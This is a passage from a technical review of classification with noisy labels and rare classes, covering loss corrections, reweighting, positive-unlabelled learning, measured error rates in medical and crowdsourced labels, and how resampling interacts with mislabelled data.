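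This plan relies on the noise being class-conditional, meaning that b is the same for high-scoring ill people as for other ill people. If the records miss mild cases more often, the estimate of b will be too low. Checking low scorers could reveal this, but so few of them are ill that it would take thousands of checks.

### The unbiased loss

Natarajan and colleagues use the flip rates to build a new loss whose average over the random flips equals the clean loss. As before, ℓ(+, v) and ℓ(−, v) are the original losses for a score v. The corrected losses for a recorded positive and a recorded negative are

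ℓ*(+, v) = [(1 − a)ℓ(+, v) − bℓ(−, v)] / J

ℓ*(−, v) = [(1 − b)ℓ(−, v) − aℓ(+, v)] / J

For a true positive, the average corrected loss over the flips is

(1 − b)ℓ*(+, v) + bℓ*(−, v)

The terms with ℓ(−, v) cancel, and the terms with ℓ(+, v) add up to [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab]ℓ(+, v)/J. The bracket equals 1 − a − b, which is J, so the average is ℓ(+, v). The same calculation works for true negatives. With enough noisy data, minimising the corrected loss therefore gives the same classifier as minimising the original loss on clean data, whatever the model class.

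For example, suppose a model trained with log loss gives a healthy person a 5% probability of illness. The original loss is 3.00 if the label is positive and 0.05 if it is negative. With a = 2% and b = 10%, the corrected losses are 3.33 and −0.016. This person gets a positive label 2% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.02 × 3.33 − 0.98 × 0.016 = 0.05, which matches the original loss for the correct negative label.

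The negative value compensates for the wrong labels of other healthy people. As J shrinks, both corrected losses get more extreme, although their average stays at 0.05.

| a | b | J | Loss, recorded positive | Loss, recorded negative | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.88 | 3.33 | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 3.36 | −0.32 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 3.98 | −0.93 | 1.96 |
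| 30% | 30% | 0.40 | 5.20 | −2.16 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 8.88 | −5.84 | 7.21 |

The gap between the two corrected losses is always the original gap divided by J. Among healthy people, the standard deviation of the corrected loss is the corrected gap times √[a(1 − a)]. Estimating their average corrected loss with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,200 healthy people in the first row and 520,000 in the last.

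Negative losses also make training harder. With the log loss, the corrected loss of a recorded negative falls without limit as the predicted probability of illness approaches zero. A model flexible enough to memorise individual cases can therefore push its training loss towards minus infinity without learning anything useful. For linear models, Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected log and squared losses remain convex and so are easy to minimise. The corrected hinge loss is generally not convex.

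### Correcting with thresholds and weights

A learner can avoid negative losses by training as usual and then moving the decision threshold to (1 + a − b)/2. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (Reeve and Kabán, 2019) studies a nearest-neighbour method that estimates a and b from the extremes and then moves the threshold in this way. If some cases are certain and η is smooth enough, the method's error falls at the best possible rate for clean labels, apart from a logarithmic factor. The paper's bound on the error in the estimated η is still proportional to 1/J.

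The second method of Natarajan and colleagues builds the threshold into training. If t is the right threshold on the true class probability, each recorded negative gets the weight α and each recorded positive the weight 1 − α, where

α = a + Jt

They proved that the weighted error rate on noisy labels is then J times the corresponding weighted error rate on clean labels, plus a constant. For the screening records and a threshold of 10%, α is 10.8%, so the weights have a ratio of 8.3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Weighting never makes a loss negative, but for losses other than the 0-1 loss the guarantee requires a flexible model, whereas the unbiased loss works with any model.

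Natarajan and colleagues tested both methods with linear logistic models on small UCI datasets, averaging over three splits. For a = 10% and b = 30%, the table shows error rates and balanced errors on clean test labels for the four datasets with a clear minority class. The prevalence is also the baseline error rate.

| Dataset | Prevalence | Error: ordinary | Error: unbiased | Error: weighted | Balanced: ordinary | Balanced: unbiased | Balanced: weighted |
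|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 29% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 38.4% | 43.7% | 34.3% |
| Diabetes | 35% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 26.6% | 36.9% | 26.3% |
| Thyroid | 30% | 17.7% | 19.7% | 17.8% | 20.7% | 32.0% | 20.6% |
| German credit | 30% | 33.1% | 28.6% | 31.7% | 30.4% | 46.1% | 29.6% |

Training with the unbiased loss lowered the error rate on three datasets but raised the balanced error on all four. On the breast cancer and credit data, the error rate was close to the baseline and the balanced error was close to 50%, so the classifier must have predicted "negative" most of the time. Even after the correction for noise, the loss still rewards accuracy, which favours the common class.

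The experiments also show a danger in choosing the weights by cross-validation on noisy labels. With a = 10% and b = 30%, α should be 40%. Yet the weighted linear SVM had exactly the same accuracy as the ordinary linear SVM on all seven datasets, which suggests that cross-validation chose equal weights. Equal weights are best for predicting the noisy labels, so cross-validation would be expected to choose them if it selected for accuracy. The correct α has to be calculated from estimates of a and b.

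In another test, Natarajan and colleagues gave their methods wrong flip rates, and accuracy usually changed little. But the true rates were equal and they measured accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about asymmetric noise with a rare class.

Menon and colleagues compared estimated flip rates with the true ones. On Spambase, with a = 40% and b = 20%, thresholds based on range estimates gave an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 10.3% for thresholds based on the true rates. On Segment, where 14% of cases are positive, the estimates of b were sometimes off by tens of percentage points, yet the error rate was 0.31% with the estimates and 0.27% with the true rates. The classes in Segment hardly overlap, so a misplaced threshold misclassifies few cases.

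### Weighting each case separately

Liu and Tao's importance reweighting gives each record its own weight, which depends on both its features and its label. The weight is the probability of that label for clean data divided by its probability for noisy data:

weight of a recorded positive = (noisy η − a) / (J × noisy η)

weight of a recorded negative = (1 − noisy η − b) / [J × (1 − noisy η)]

In the screening records, someone with a 0.1% probability of illness has a noisy η of 2.09%, so a positive label for this person gets a weight of 0.05 and hardly affects training. For someone with a 90% probability of illness, a positive label gets a weight of 1.11 and a negative one 0.53. As with the unbiased loss, the weighted average loss equals the clean loss, but no weight is negative, so a convex loss stays convex.

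However, the learner has to estimate noisy η for every training case before training begins. For a rare class, noisy η is often close to a, which makes the numerator noisy η − a very small. If the learner took a to be 2.05% instead of 2%, the weight of 0.05 would fall to 0.02. Liu and Tao got poor results when they estimated noisy η with a simple probabilistic classifier such as logistic regression, and they recommend estimating density ratios instead. Their error bound for that method can shrink as slowly as the inverse fourth root of the number of records in the smaller recorded class, so halving the bound could take 16 times as many records in that class.

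### Backward and forward correction in neural networks

Patrini and colleagues adapted these ideas to neural networks with any number of classes. They collect the flip rates in a matrix T, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded class. For two classes, the positive row is (1 − b, b) and the negative row is (a, 1 − a).

Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. With two classes, this is exactly the unbiased loss. Forward correction leaves the loss alone and changes the predictions. If the network gives a probability p of illness, the probability of a positive label is

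q = a + Jp

and training compares q with the recorded label. The network learns to predict the noisy labels through this extra step, so p itself has to approach the clean probability. At the end, the user removes the step and keeps p.

Forward correction never produces negative losses and doesn't require inverting T. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the best solution for a sufficiently flexible network and does not make the loss unbiased for every model. It also resembles importance reweighting. When the network gives a 0.1% probability of illness but the label is positive, the gradient at the network's output is about 4% as large as in ordinary training.

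Patrini and colleagues corrupted the training labels of several balanced datasets and tested on clean labels. In the three image datasets, they changed 60% of the labels in each affected class to one similar class. In IMDB, a set of film reviews with two classes, the flip rates were 5% and 40%. The table gives test accuracy.

| Dataset | No noise | Noise, no correction | Backward, true T | Backward, estimated T | Forward, true T | Forward, estimated T |
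|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 93.0% | 67.4% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (32 layers) | 90.1% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 66.7% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 18.5% | 68.4% | 15.9% |
| IMDB (recurrent network) | 87.8% | 71.4% | 83.6% | 82.3% | 84.7% | 84.2% |

With the true flip rates, forward correction recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to label noise on the images. Backward correction did worse, which Patrini and colleagues attribute to the matrix inversion or to the changed shape of the loss. Estimating T instead of using the true rates lowered accuracy far more on the images than on the reviews.

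Part of the reason is that the noise was too strong for the estimator. In MNIST, 60% of the twos were labeled "seven", while only 40% of the sevens kept that label. The images most likely to be labeled "seven" were therefore twos, so the estimator used a two as its clearest example of a seven. This cannot happen with two classes as long as J is positive.

Patrini and colleagues also used Clothing1M, a million web images of clothes in 14 classes with naturally noisy labels, and estimated T from 50,000 images that also had clean labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the 50,000 clean labels alone gave 75.2%, so the clean labels were more useful as training data than for measuring the noise. Training on the noisy images with forward correction and then on the clean ones gave 80.4%. They did not run the same two stages without the correction, so its share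 of the final gain is unknown.

### Combining noise correction with class weights

Noise correction makes training behave as if the labels were clean, but a learner trained on clean labels may still misclassify much of a rare class. The usual remedy is to weight each class in inverse proportion to its size, which targets balanced error. These weights apply to the true classes, so the learner should multiply the losses ℓ(+, v) and ℓ(−, v) by their respective class weights before applying the noise correction.

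Reversing the order causes a large bias. Suppose a learner computes the unbiased loss for the screening records and then multiplies it by 99 for recorded positives and by 1 for recorded negatives. The healthy person with a predicted probability of 5% should have an average loss of 0.05. But 2% of such people are recorded as positive, and their losses are multiplied by 99, so the average is about 6.6. The learner will reduce this loss by raising its predictions for healthy people.

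The weights must also match the labels that the loss refers to. The table below uses the earlier blood value, with means of −1 and +1, equal standard deviations, a prevalence of 1%, and a = b = 10%. All four learners have unlimited data and a flexible model.

| Training loss | Weights from recorded prevalence (10.8%) | Weights from true prevalence (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Finds 84% of the ill, flags 16% of the healthy | Flags everyone |
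| Noise-corrected | Finds 40% of the ill, flags 1.2% of the healthy | Finds 84% of the ill, flags 16% of the healthy |

Because balanced error is immune to this noise, the ordinary loss can take its class weights from the recorded prevalence, but the noise-corrected loss needs weights from the true prevalence. Weighting the corrected loss by the recorded prevalence raises the threshold on the true class probability from 1% to 10.8% and halves recall. This mistake is easy to make because learners can directly measure only the recorded prevalence.

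Resampling the data by recorded label changes the flip rates, so a learner that corrects for noise after resampling has to use the new rates.

With more than two classes, label noise can change which classes appear rare. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) studies noise that relabels cases from rare classes as common ones, which makes the rare classes look even smaller. According to the paper, such noise can change how the classes rank by size, in which case weights based on the recorded counts may favour the wrong class.

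## In real data, which class receives the errors?

Labels that an institution collects in the course of its work usually mark positives as negative at a higher rate than they mark negatives as positive, so b is larger than a. When annotators look at every case, either rate can be larger, and either can change with prevalence.

### Records that miss positives

Hospitals and insurers record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that compared these codes with a better reference, most often the patient's medical chart. The middle half of the estimates ran from 44% to 91% for sensitivity and from 90% to 99.6% for specificity. These ranges correspond to flip rates of 9% to 56% for b and 0.4% to 10% for a.

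If a code misses 30% of patients with the disease (b = 30%) and is wrongly given to 2% of those without it (a = 2%), false positives still outnumber false negatives when fewer than about 6% of patients have the disease. In the middle half of the studies that measured the share of recorded positives that were wrong, that share was between 9% and 41%.

The rates also differ greatly between diseases. *Validity of administrative data in recording sepsis* found sensitivities from 6% to 82%, and in the median study only half of the sepsis codes were right. For US veterans with depression, *Validation of key behaviourally based mental health diagnoses in administrative data* reports that codes captured at most 17% of the suicide attempts described in patients' charts. The charts are not perfect either. Campbell and colleagues rated 45% of their studies as having a high risk of bias in the reference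 standard. A diagnosis the doctor never wrote down is missing from both the chart and the codes, so the measured b is too low.

Most of the asymmetry comes from how a positive label gets into the records. The patient has to see a doctor, the doctor has to recognise the disease and write it down, and a coder has to choose the right code. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, 34% of true positives are labelled negative (b = 0.34). A false positive requires somebody to enter that particular disease by mistake.

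For a medicine's side effect to be recorded, a doctor or patient must also report it. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir collected studies that searched intensively for such reactions and then counted how many had reached the authorities. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. Fraud that nobody notices or reports is likewise missing from the records.

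Knowledge bases, which are databases of facts such as who produced a song, are incomplete. DocRED is a dataset for training programs to find such facts in Wikipedia articles. Annotators reviewed candidate facts from the knowledge base Wikidata and from a model, and removed the wrong ones. Any fact that neither source had proposed counted as false, even if the article stated it. For example, one article names two producers of a Taylor Swift song, but DocRED recorded only one.

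In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used newer models to propose more candidate facts for 4,053 of the articles and had people check them. The number of recorded facts rose from 50,503 to 120,664, so if the additions are right, b had been at least 58%. They did not re-check the original positives, so their work gives no estimate of a. An article has about 38,000 possible facts, only about 30 of them true, so the missing facts made up 0.05% of the recorded negatives. A check of 1,000 random negatives would probably have found no errors.

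### Labels that invent positives

In NYT10, a dataset that combines New York Times articles with the knowledge base Freebase, distant supervision produced more false negatives than false positives, although it is better known for false positives. If a knowledge base lists someone as the chief executive of a company, this method gives the label "chief executive" to sentences that mention both, including a sentence about the person selling shares. Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) checked the NYT10 labels in *Manual Evaluation Matters* and found that 31% of the labelled facts were wrong, while 66% of the facts that annotators found in the text were missing from the labels.

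That is roughly 590 false positives and 2,600 false negatives. The true number of false negatives is probably higher, because Gao and colleagues checked every sentence with a positive label but only the 5,000 most promising sentences without one. Here, distant supervision produced false positives, but gaps in the knowledge base caused over four times as many false negatives.

Inexperienced annotators can have a higher false-positive rate than false-negative rate. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, anonymous online workers judged photographs of the retina after a short training exercise. Measured against experts, their sensitivity was 87% and their specificity was 71%, so a was 29% and b was 13%. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* suggests that inexperienced annotators may overuse labels for fear of missing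 a finding. In that study, a majority vote gave fewer false positives than individual annotators did.

The fear of missing cases also affects the design of alarms and keyword rules. A designer who cares most about misses will set an alarm to go off on weak evidence, which lowers the miss rate b and raises the false-alarm rate a. A keyword search that counts every mention of a disease will also count notes that rule it out.

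### When annotators expect a rare class to be rare

The flip rates of human annotators can depend on prevalence. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, at 50% prevalence. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the session. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

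The comparison is confounded because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment. But the same pattern appears in laboratory studies that change only prevalence. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an early study with simulated airport baggage, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

Psychologists distinguish an observer's ability to tell targets from other things from the observer's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while ability did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from the less precise studies and more than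 half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

The mammogram results only partly fit this account. Under the usual model with two normal distributions, a stricter criterion that raised misses from 12% to 30% would have lowered false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. With only 50 healthy cases, some of that gap may be due to chance. Inattention is another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to inattention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people.

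Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where observers learned after each trial whether they had been right. When people sort items one at a time without this feedback, the effect can reverse, so that they count more borderline items as members of the rare class. Annotators seldom learn whether a label was right, so rarity might raise a instead of b in some labelling tasks. In visual search, removing feedback has weakened the usual effect but not reliably reversed it.

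Error rates from a balanced audit can therefore be badly wrong for a screening programme. With the clinic's rates of a = 20% and b = 30%, radiologists would flag 20.5% of women at a prevalence of 1%. With the balanced session's rates of a = 27% and b = 12%, the Rogan–Gladen formula would then give an estimated prevalence of −11%. An expert who re-checks recorded negatives for missed cases is also searching for rare targets and will probably miss some.

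### How constant are the flip rates?

Surveys on embarrassing subjects can create symmetric noise on purpose. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed one way to do this, the randomised-response method, in 1965. A spinner that only the respondent can see decides whether they answer a question or its opposite. If it picks the opposite 30% of the time, a and b are both 30%, provided people follow the instructions.

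Random clerical errors can be asymmetric for a single class even when they treat all classes alike. Suppose there are ten equally common codes, and a clerk mistypes 18% of entries, each time replacing the correct code with one of the other nine at random. For any one code, 18% of its own entries are given a different code (b), but only 2% of the other entries are given this one (a). With a hundred codes, a would be about 0.2%. The numbers of false positives and false negatives stay equal because the lower rate applies to proportionally more entries.

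In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured human errors directly by paying three online workers to label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, creating a dataset called CIFAR-10N. About 18% of individual labels were wrong. Workers confused trucks and automobiles 25% to 30% of the time and often mistook one animal for another. The remaining errors were rare and spread fairly evenly, so symmetric noise described only those. Errors were also uneven within confused pairs, since workers preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer".

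In CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes of 500 images each, workers chose "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. Some of these flips are not really mistakes, because several photographs officially labeled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish.

Errors also tended to fall on the same images. If every image had been equally hard and the workers had erred independently, at least one of the three labels would have been wrong for 44% of images, and a majority vote would have been wrong for at most 8.3%. The actual figures were 40% and 9.0%. Differences between classes could explain this, so Wei and colleagues also tested whether error rates varied within a class.

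They divided the images of each class into five clusters by feature similarity and calculated how often each cluster received each label. For comparison, they generated artificial noise with the same average rates for each class but no dependence on features. The human flip rates differed far more between clusters than the artificial ones did, and the test rejected constant rates with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. That p-value is probably too small, because the test used ten slightly altered runs on the same images as separate data.

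The effect on training better shows how much this matters, so the table gives accuracy on clean test labels for networks trained on the human labels and on the artificial ones. The "Worst" set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, so no real annotator produced it.

| Training labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training, human noise | Ordinary training, artificial noise | Forward correction, human noise | Forward correction, artificial noise |
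|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 88.2% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, first worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Experiments with artificial class-conditional noise would have overstated accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4 to 9 points. On CIFAR-100 the difference almost disappears, so constant noise rates for each class are a reasonable approximation there, at least for predicting accuracy. Neither dataset has a rare class.

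### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

In some datasets, a recorded positive is almost always right, but a missing label is very weak evidence of a negative. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) gives the example of a "like" button, which records approval but never disapproval. In such cases, researchers set *a* to zero and call the recorded negatives unlabelled.

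Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, had this problem when they wanted to find proteins missing from a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. No one had compiled a list of proteins that did not belong in the database.

When the positive class is rare, it is risky to set a to zero just because it is small. If prevalence is 1%, a is 0.4% (the low end of the range for diagnosis codes) and b is 50%, then 44% of the recorded positives are wrong.

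If a really is zero, a case can get a positive label only if it is truly positive. The probability of a positive label for someone with given features is therefore the probability η that this person is ill, multiplied by the probability that an ill person with those features gets a label. Elkan and Noto assume that this second probability is the same for all ill people, namely 1 − b. Then

noisy η = (1 − b)η

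This is the earlier formula a + Jη with a = 0. They remark that nobody had published the result before, although its proof takes only a few lines. A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled cases ranks them correctly, but its scores are all too low by the same factor, 1 − b. A threshold of one half on η therefore becomes (1 − b)/2 on these scores, and a learner that keeps one half will miss positives.

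Tan and colleagues deliberately added such noise to Re-TACRED, a corrected dataset for finding relations in single sentences. They changed 30% of the positive labels to "no relation" in both the training and the evaluation data. The F1 of a strong model fell from 90.9% to 68.5%. Measured recall fell from 91.3% to 71.7%, and this figure is still correct if they chose the labels at random. Measured precision fell from 90.6% to 65.6%, but dividing by 1 − b, or 0.7, gives a true precision of about 94%. The model had become less likely to assign a relation, as the formula predicts. Its true F1 was about 81%, so more than half of the measured drop in F1 came from scoring the model on incomplete labels.

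### Recovering the scale

The learner needs b to restore the scale. Elkan and Noto estimate 1 − b as the classifier's average score on labelled positives held out of training. This estimate is correct only if the features of every labelled case make it certain that the case is positive. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) calls that assumption unrealistic. In the blood value example, with means of −1 and +1 and a prevalence of 10%, the average η among ill people is only about 47%. If b is 50%, the method would estimate b as 76% and the prevalence as 21%.

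With a value for b, the learner can also correct the training data. Elkan and Noto enter each unlabelled case twice, once as a positive with weight w and once as a negative with weight 1 − w, where

w = b/(1 − b) × noisy η/(1 − noisy η)

This weight is the probability that an unlabelled case is truly positive. If b is 50%, someone with a 90% probability of illness has a noisy η of 45%, so w is 82%. Elkan and Noto tested their methods on 2,453 known proteins and 4,906 unlabelled ones. A manual check had found that 348 of the unlabelled proteins belonged in the database. Their methods outperformed the best earlier approach.

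### When labelled positives are not a random sample

The derivation needs labelled positives to be a random sample of all positives, which Elkan and Noto call "selected completely at random". *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) argues that most such data have selection biases, because people tend to label the positives that are easiest to obtain or most obvious.

If an ill person's chance of being labelled ill depends only on how obvious the case is, the noisy labels can still rank people correctly by risk. Suppose ill people with an η of 90% have an 80% chance of being labelled ill, and ill people with an η of 30% have a 20% chance. The noisy class probabilities at those two values of η are 72% and 6%. The order is right, but a threefold difference in risk looks twelvefold, and multiplying by a single factor cannot correct both probabilities.

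If labelling depends on something unrelated to risk, the ranking by risk can also be wrong. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, had reached the national monitoring programme. In an Australian hospital, doctors had reported 72% of severe skin reactions. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* says that reporting may also depend on how new the drug is, who reports and media attention. If a new drug and an old one both harmed 1% of patients, but doctors reported 15% of the reactions to the new drug and 5% of those to the old one, a learner would estimate that the new drug was three times as dangerous, and more reports of the same kind would only increase the apparent certainty of that estimate.

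Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, let the chance that a positive case is labelled vary with its known attributes. If b is known for each combination of attributes, the learner can use that value in the unbiased loss from the previous section. The learner cannot estimate b from the noisy labels alone. They determine only the product (1 − b)η, so a low score could mean either a low risk or a low chance of being labelled.

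### The unbiased and non-negative risk estimators

Learners can also train without estimating a probability for each unlabelled case. The average loss over a population consists of the losses on ill people and on healthy people. No healthy person has a confirmed label, but the healthy are whoever remains after one removes the ill from the population. Their share of the loss can therefore be found by subtraction:

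average loss = π × L(ill, +) + [L(all, −) − π × L(ill, −)]

L(ill, −) is the average loss on the labelled positives if their labels were negative, and L(ill, +) is the average loss on the same people with their positive labels. L(all, −) is the average loss on a random sample of the whole population with everyone labelled negative. The bracketed term estimates the contribution of healthy people. If all the records come from one population, this unbiased risk estimator gives the same total as the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues with a = 0.

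Kiryo and colleagues review a theoretical result that learning from positive and unlabelled data can beat ordinary learning if

π/√(labelled positives) + 1/√(unlabelled cases) < (1 − π)/√(confirmed negatives)

Unlabelled data are a good substitute for confirmed negatives when positives are rare, since almost all unlabelled cases are then negative. With a prevalence of 1% and 100 labelled positives, using 10,000 unlabelled cases gives a smaller upper bound on the error than using confirmed negatives, unless there are more than about 8,100 of them. The actual errors may compare differently, and the result requires a model that is not too flexible.

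As with the unbiased loss, a flexible model can lower this loss by making the subtracted term large. Suppose π is 10% and a network memorises the labelled positives, giving each a 99.99% probability of illness, while it gives everyone else 5%. With log loss, L(ill, −) is 9.21 and L(all, −) is 0.05, so the bracket is 0.05 − 0.92, or −0.87, even though healthy people cannot have a negative loss.

Kiryo and colleagues therefore replace the bracket by zero whenever it is negative:

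average loss = π × L(ill, +) + max{0, L(all, −) − π × L(ill, −)}

During training, if a batch makes the bracket negative, their algorithm takes a step to raise it. This non-negative estimator is slightly too high on average, but under mild conditions the bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

One experiment tested both estimators by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The unbiased estimator at first gave a lower test loss than ordinary training on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but ended with a higher one. The non-negative estimator ended with the lowest loss of the three. About half of the digits were positive, so the experiment did not test a rare class.

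Both estimators need a value for π, and a wrong value moves the decision threshold. With the 0-1 loss and unlimited data, a learner flags cases whose η is above

true π / (2 × assumed π)

If the true prevalence is 1% and the learner uses 2%, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. If the learner uses 0.5%, the threshold rises to 100% and it flags nobody, so for a rare class, an error of half a percentage point in π is enough to make the classifier useless.

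In a single dataset, π equals the recorded prevalence divided by 1 − b, so knowing b is enough to calculate π. If researchers collected the labelled positives separately, they chose how many to collect. Elkan and Noto cite a proof that π is then impossible to identify without further assumptions, such as the mutual irreducibility condition from the previous section.

Even with the correct π, both estimators give the rare class a weight of only π in the average loss. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) therefore combines a non-negative estimator with a loss designed for imbalanced classes. If the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives and the goal is only a good ranking or a low balanced error, a learner can train on the recorded labels without correcting them or using π.

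## What happens when a model is trained on data that are both imbalanced and mislabelled?

When researchers artificially flip labels in imbalanced data, performance on the rare class drops sharply. The size of the drop depends on which class's labels are wrong and how the researchers try to correct the imbalance. Early experiments used standard classifiers on small datasets. Later ones used neural networks on images, where the usual method of finding wrong labels tends to discard examples of the rare class along with the mislabelled ones.

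### Flipping positives or flipping negatives

Researchers at Florida Atlantic University studied this combination in the 2000s. *Knowledge discovery from imbalanced and noisy data* (Van Hulse and Khoshgoftaar, 2009) is a long article about it. *Identifying Learners Robust to Low Quality Data* (Folleco, Khoshgoftaar and colleagues, 2009) tested 11 kinds of classifier on seven NASA datasets describing pieces of software. The positives, which were pieces likely to contain faults, made up between 6% and 20% of each dataset.

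The number of flipped labels depended on the size of the rare class. At a noise level of 30%, a dataset with 100 positives and 900 negatives got 60 flips, twice 30% of the positives. Folleco and colleagues varied how many of the flips came from each class. If three-quarters came from the positives, 45 faulty pieces lost their positive label and 15 sound pieces gained one. The class labels in the test data stayed correct. The experiment also corrupted some of the features, so the figures below reflect both kinds of error, but the comparison between rows concerns the labels. F1 uses a threshold of 0.5.

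| Share of flips taken from the positives | AUC, mean of 11 classifiers | F1, mean of 11 classifiers | F1, random forest | F1, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Flipping positive labels hurt much more than flipping the same number of negative ones. The last row understates the harm because it leaves out the heaviest noise level, which would have removed every positive label. Random forests kept an AUC of 0.98 when all the flips came from the positives, while the support vector machine fell from 0.99 to 0.88.

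This seems to contradict what Menon and colleagues found on their thyroid data, where flipping 10% of the negatives did more damage than flipping 10% of the positives, but they compared equal flip rates rather than equal numbers of flips. With 900 negatives and 100 positives, equal flip rates produce nine times as many wrong labels among the negatives, while equal numbers of flips make b nine times as large as a. In the example with 60 flips, a is 6.7% if they all come from the negatives, and b is 60% if they all come from the positives.

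F1 fell much further than AUC because of the threshold. When b is 60% and a is zero, the probability of a positive noisy label never exceeds 40%, so a classifier that estimates this probability well and keeps a threshold of one half will predict no positives. AUC probably fell because so few correctly labelled positives remained, as one dataset had only 20 positives to begin with.

### Resampling repeats the wrong labels

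A common remedy for imbalance is to resample the training data until the two classes are the same size. Random oversampling does this by copying positive records. In the screening records, each of the 2,880 recorded positives would appear about 34 times, so the 1,980 healthy people with a positive label would account for about 67,000 records. As before, 69% of the positive labels would be wrong, but the learning algorithm would count each copy as independent evidence. If a decision tree is set to require ten similar records for a rule, the copies of a single mislabelled person could now be enough.

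Random undersampling instead deletes negative records. Here it would discard about 94,000 of them, of which only about 100 are mislabelled, and keep all 1,980 false positives. *A Noise-Filtered Under-Sampling Scheme for Imbalanced Classification* (2017) therefore applies a noise filter before undersampling. Neither kind of resampling corrects the label of an ill person recorded as healthy.

SMOTE, the most popular oversampling method, creates new positives instead of copying old ones. It picks a recorded positive and one of its nearest neighbours among the other recorded positives, and puts an artificial case between them. Koziarski, Woźniak and Krawczyk (2020), in *Combined Cleaning and Resampling Algorithm for Multi-Class Imbalanced Data with Label Noise*, point out that SMOTE assumes the positives form uniform clusters. If it pairs two healthy people who were wrongly labelled positive,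 it adds more false positives between them.

Their own method draws a sphere around each recorded positive and removes the negatives inside before it adds artificial positives. Each sphere has a fixed allowance for growth, which it uses up faster with every negative it encloses, so a lone positive surrounded by negatives gets a small sphere. If that positive is mislabelled, the small sphere limits the damage, although the negatives removed will have been correctly labelled.

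Weighting the classes has the same weakness as copying, because it also gives the false positives extra weight. Zhu, Wu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of the Noise Impact on Cost-Sensitive Learning* that wrong labels are a particular concern when errors on some class are extremely serious.

Removing wrong labels before resampling seems sensible, then, but a filter can easily delete rare cases that are correctly labelled. One standard filter deletes a record if most of its nearest neighbours have the other label. Suppose 30% of the people with certain blood values are ill and every label is correct. A filter that uses three neighbours would delete 78% of the ill people in this group and 22% of the healthy ones. Koziarski and colleagues say that it can be impossible to tell outliers from mislabelled cases in sparse regions.

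Folleco and colleagues had similarly cleaned their own data before adding noise. In the largest dataset, cleaning removed half of the 470 positives and 8% of the negatives. Some of the deleted positives were probably genuine but hard to recognise. The classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.99 across the seven cleaned datasets, so the results apply to classes that hardly overlap. *Label Noise Detection under the Noise at Random Model with Ensemble Filters* (2021) reports that the same noise detection method can perform very differently on balanced and imbalanced data, even under the same noise model.

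### Why low-loss selection discards the rare class

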